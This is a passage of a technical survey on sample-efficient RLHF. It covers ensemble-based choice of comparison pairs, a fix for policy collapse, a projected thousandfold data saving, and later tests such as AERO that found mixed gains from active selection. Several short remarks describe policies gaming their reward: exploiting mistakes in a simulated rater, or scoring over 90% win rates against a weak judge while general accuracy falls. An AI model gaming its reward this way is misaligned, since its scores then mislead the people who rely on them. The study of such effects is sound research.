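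The information-directed algorithm needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match offline training with 200,000, but this tenfold saving combines the effects of several changes. Going from offline to periodic training lets the learner compare newer and better responses. Going from periodic to online training makes the updates incremental and also changes how the learner trains its policy. Going from online to information-directed training is the cleanest comparison because it mainly changes how the learner chooses pairs. It also adds a more flexible reward head, but this head did not improve the other algorithms. Asghari and colleagues conclude that online learning and exploration each contribute a large gain.

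The algorithm updates the reward model with one gradient step on each new batch of choices. In that sense it is also a one-pass method, though it uses a variant of Adam and keeps no matrix of past comparisons. A version that updated the policy directly, without a reward model, did better than offline training but much worse than the online algorithm.

### The nudge that prevents collapse

When the policy was trained incrementally, its performance collapsed after some number of batches, a problem the reward theory does not address. Lowering the learning rate delayed the collapse, and returning to an earlier version of the policy avoided it, but both gave worse results than the solution Asghari and colleagues found.

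The policy update changes the probability of a response in proportion to p − ½, where p is the estimated probability that it beats the other response in its pair. If p = 0.7 for one response, it gets a signal of +0.2 and the other gets −0.2. The update then adds a small positive number ε to every signal. With ε = 0.05, chosen here for illustration, the signals become +0.25 and −0.15, and two equally good responses each get +0.05 instead of zero.

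The evidence for adding a small positive signal to every sampled response is experimental. The signal may help because the learner samples only from the five most likely tokens at each step. Lowering the probability of a losing response can move probability to the many tokens outside those five, which the learner never samples and so never corrects. The positive signal pushes probability back toward the sampled responses.

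### Measuring uncertainty with an ensemble

The information-directed algorithm uses 100 additional estimates of the reward to choose pairs. Each is the sum of two small neural networks that take the shared language model's output as input. The first network has random weights that never change, while the second trains on the raters' choices. Training cancels out the random part for pairs similar to those already compared, so the estimates agree on those pairs but differ on unfamiliar ones, where the random parts remain.

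The learner samples sixteen responses to each prompt, which make 120 pairs. It requests feedback on the pair whose predicted probability of winning varies most across the ensemble. In one example, the task is to classify a sentence's sentiment as positive or negative. The variance is lowest for the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." and highest for "positive" and "Neutral."

The rule avoids pairs in which one response is predicted to be much better, because it measures the variance of probabilities instead of rewards. If two estimates of the reward difference are 4.5 and 5.5, the predicted probabilities are 98.9% and 99.6%, which hardly differ. If the estimates are −0.5 and 0.5, the probabilities are 38% and 62%. The slope σ′ in the selection rule of Lee and colleagues has a similar effect.

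The same group had already used such an ensemble to choose queries in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), and reached high performance with far fewer queries. They trained only the reward model and left the language model fixed.

### The projected thousandfold gain

Asghari and colleagues also project that their algorithm would match offline training on a billion choices after only a million. This thousandfold gain is an extrapolation. They fitted a curve of the form

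w(n) = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b)

to the win rates w of each method after n choices, and extended both curves. If b is r times as large for the exploring method as for the offline one, the gain grows in proportion to n^(r−1). Going from a tenfold gain at 20,000 choices to a thousandfold gain at a million implies that r is about 2.2. If r were 1.5, the gain at a million would be only about 70. The projection also extends the offline curve to 5,000 times as many choices as there were training prompts, and nothing in the experiment shows that either curve keeps its shape for that long.

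The tenfold gain was measured under favourable conditions. The simulator follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when raters deviate from it. The simulator also evaluates the final policy, so any gain the policy makes by exploiting mistakes in the simulator's preferences counts as an improvement. No theorem covers the method, because the features change during training and there is no proof that the ensemble's range of estimates contains the true reward.

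### Later tests of active choice

Asghari and colleagues say that they do not aim to give enough detail for others to reproduce their results. Later experiments therefore test similar ideas in different systems. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) uses an ensemble to decide which prompts need a rater. Each member votes for the best of 20 responses. If the votes are divided, the learner asks the rater to compare a pair of responses. Otherwise, it trains the policy on the ensemble's preference. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark judged by a language model, with the number of rater answers in brackets. SEA is an earlier method that also explores with an ensemble.

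| Model | Online DPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12.9% (64,000) | 14.2% (45,300) | 15.3% (31,500) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.8% (64,000) | 11.5% (45,300) | 11.7% (27,300) |
| Llama-3-8B | 40.5% (38,400) | 44.4% (27,300) | 44.4% (18,300) |

AERO used about half as many answers as online DPO and 30% to 40% fewer than SEA, with results at least as good. The 8-billion-parameter comparison used a single run. To test whether the ensemble's disagreement mattered, Singhal and colleagues also chose the same share of prompts at random to send to the rater. Over three runs with the smaller Llama model, random selection gave a lower average win rate than AERO at every budget they compared.

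Other experiments found no benefit from active choice. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which choosing comparisons by ensemble uncertainty did no better than choosing at random. The measured uncertainty was only weakly related to the reward model's errors. Gleave and Irving attributed this partly to the similarity of the ensemble members, which all came from one language model. The DeepMind ensemble uses fixed random networks to keep its members different.

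Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, compared random selection of pairs with an active method on four models of up to 7 billion parameters. The active method produced no consistent gain in win rate and took about 20 times as long per round, but it did prevent some collapses. When Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness with a safety reward model as judge, random selection lowered average accuracy on general benchmarks by 9.6 points, with very large variation between runs, while active selection left it almost unchanged.

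This result has little bearing on the DeepMind rule, because the active method picks prompts that draw varied responses from the policy, then the pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward. Like the best-and-worst rule of Li and colleagues, it favours pairs whose outcome the learner can already predict. Oh and colleagues also show that win rates can mislead. With a weak reward model as judge, some policies won more than 90% of comparisons while their accuracy on general benchmarks fell by more than 10 points.

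### When exploration bonuses help

Some refitting methods add exploration bonuses to the training objective, but the gains on ordinary prompts are usually small. Li, Oh and Li trained Llama-3-8B with a reward model as the rater and measured how often the trained model beat the starting model. Plain iterative DPO won 73.1% of the time, the versions with their three bonuses won 74.3% to 75.0%, and XPO and VPO won 72.4% and 71.6%.

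The gains were larger when Li, Oh and Li trained another model, Qwen2.5-7B, only on mathematics problems that it had failed to solve in two attempts. They tested it on three standard mathematics benchmarks, counting a problem as solved if at least one of 16 attempts was correct. The average score rose from 56.9% with DPO to between 61.9% and 62.8% with a bonus. This fits the theory behind XPO, in which passive sampling fails when the starting model rarely produces the best response.

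DEPO, whose bonus depends on which pairs the data already cover, reached 41.6% on AlpacaEval after three rounds of training, against 36.1% for DPO. But when the preference model used in training judged the responses, DEPO's advantage was only 1.6 points on each of two sets of prompts. Zhang, Tang and colleagues found that DEPO did slightly worse than DPO on both sets when the bonus had twice its default weight or a tenth of it.

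Another experiment tested two ways of drawing pairs of responses. Drawing both responses from the current policy gave a win rate of 92.5%, compared with 91.7% when one came from the previous policy and the other from the reference model. Several of the regret proofs rely on responses from the reference model, but in practice those responses may lose too easily to be informative.

### Tests with human raters

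All of these online experiments used automated raters rather than people during training: reward models, language models or, in a few tests, programs that checked whether an answer was correct. Singhal and colleagues leave noisy and human feedback to future work. Their simulated rater always prefers the response with the higher score, which makes close comparisons unrealistically easy. If the rewards of two responses differ by only 0.1, one judgment from this rater shows which is better, whereas a learner needs about a thousand judgments from a Bradley–Terry rater to be fairly sure.
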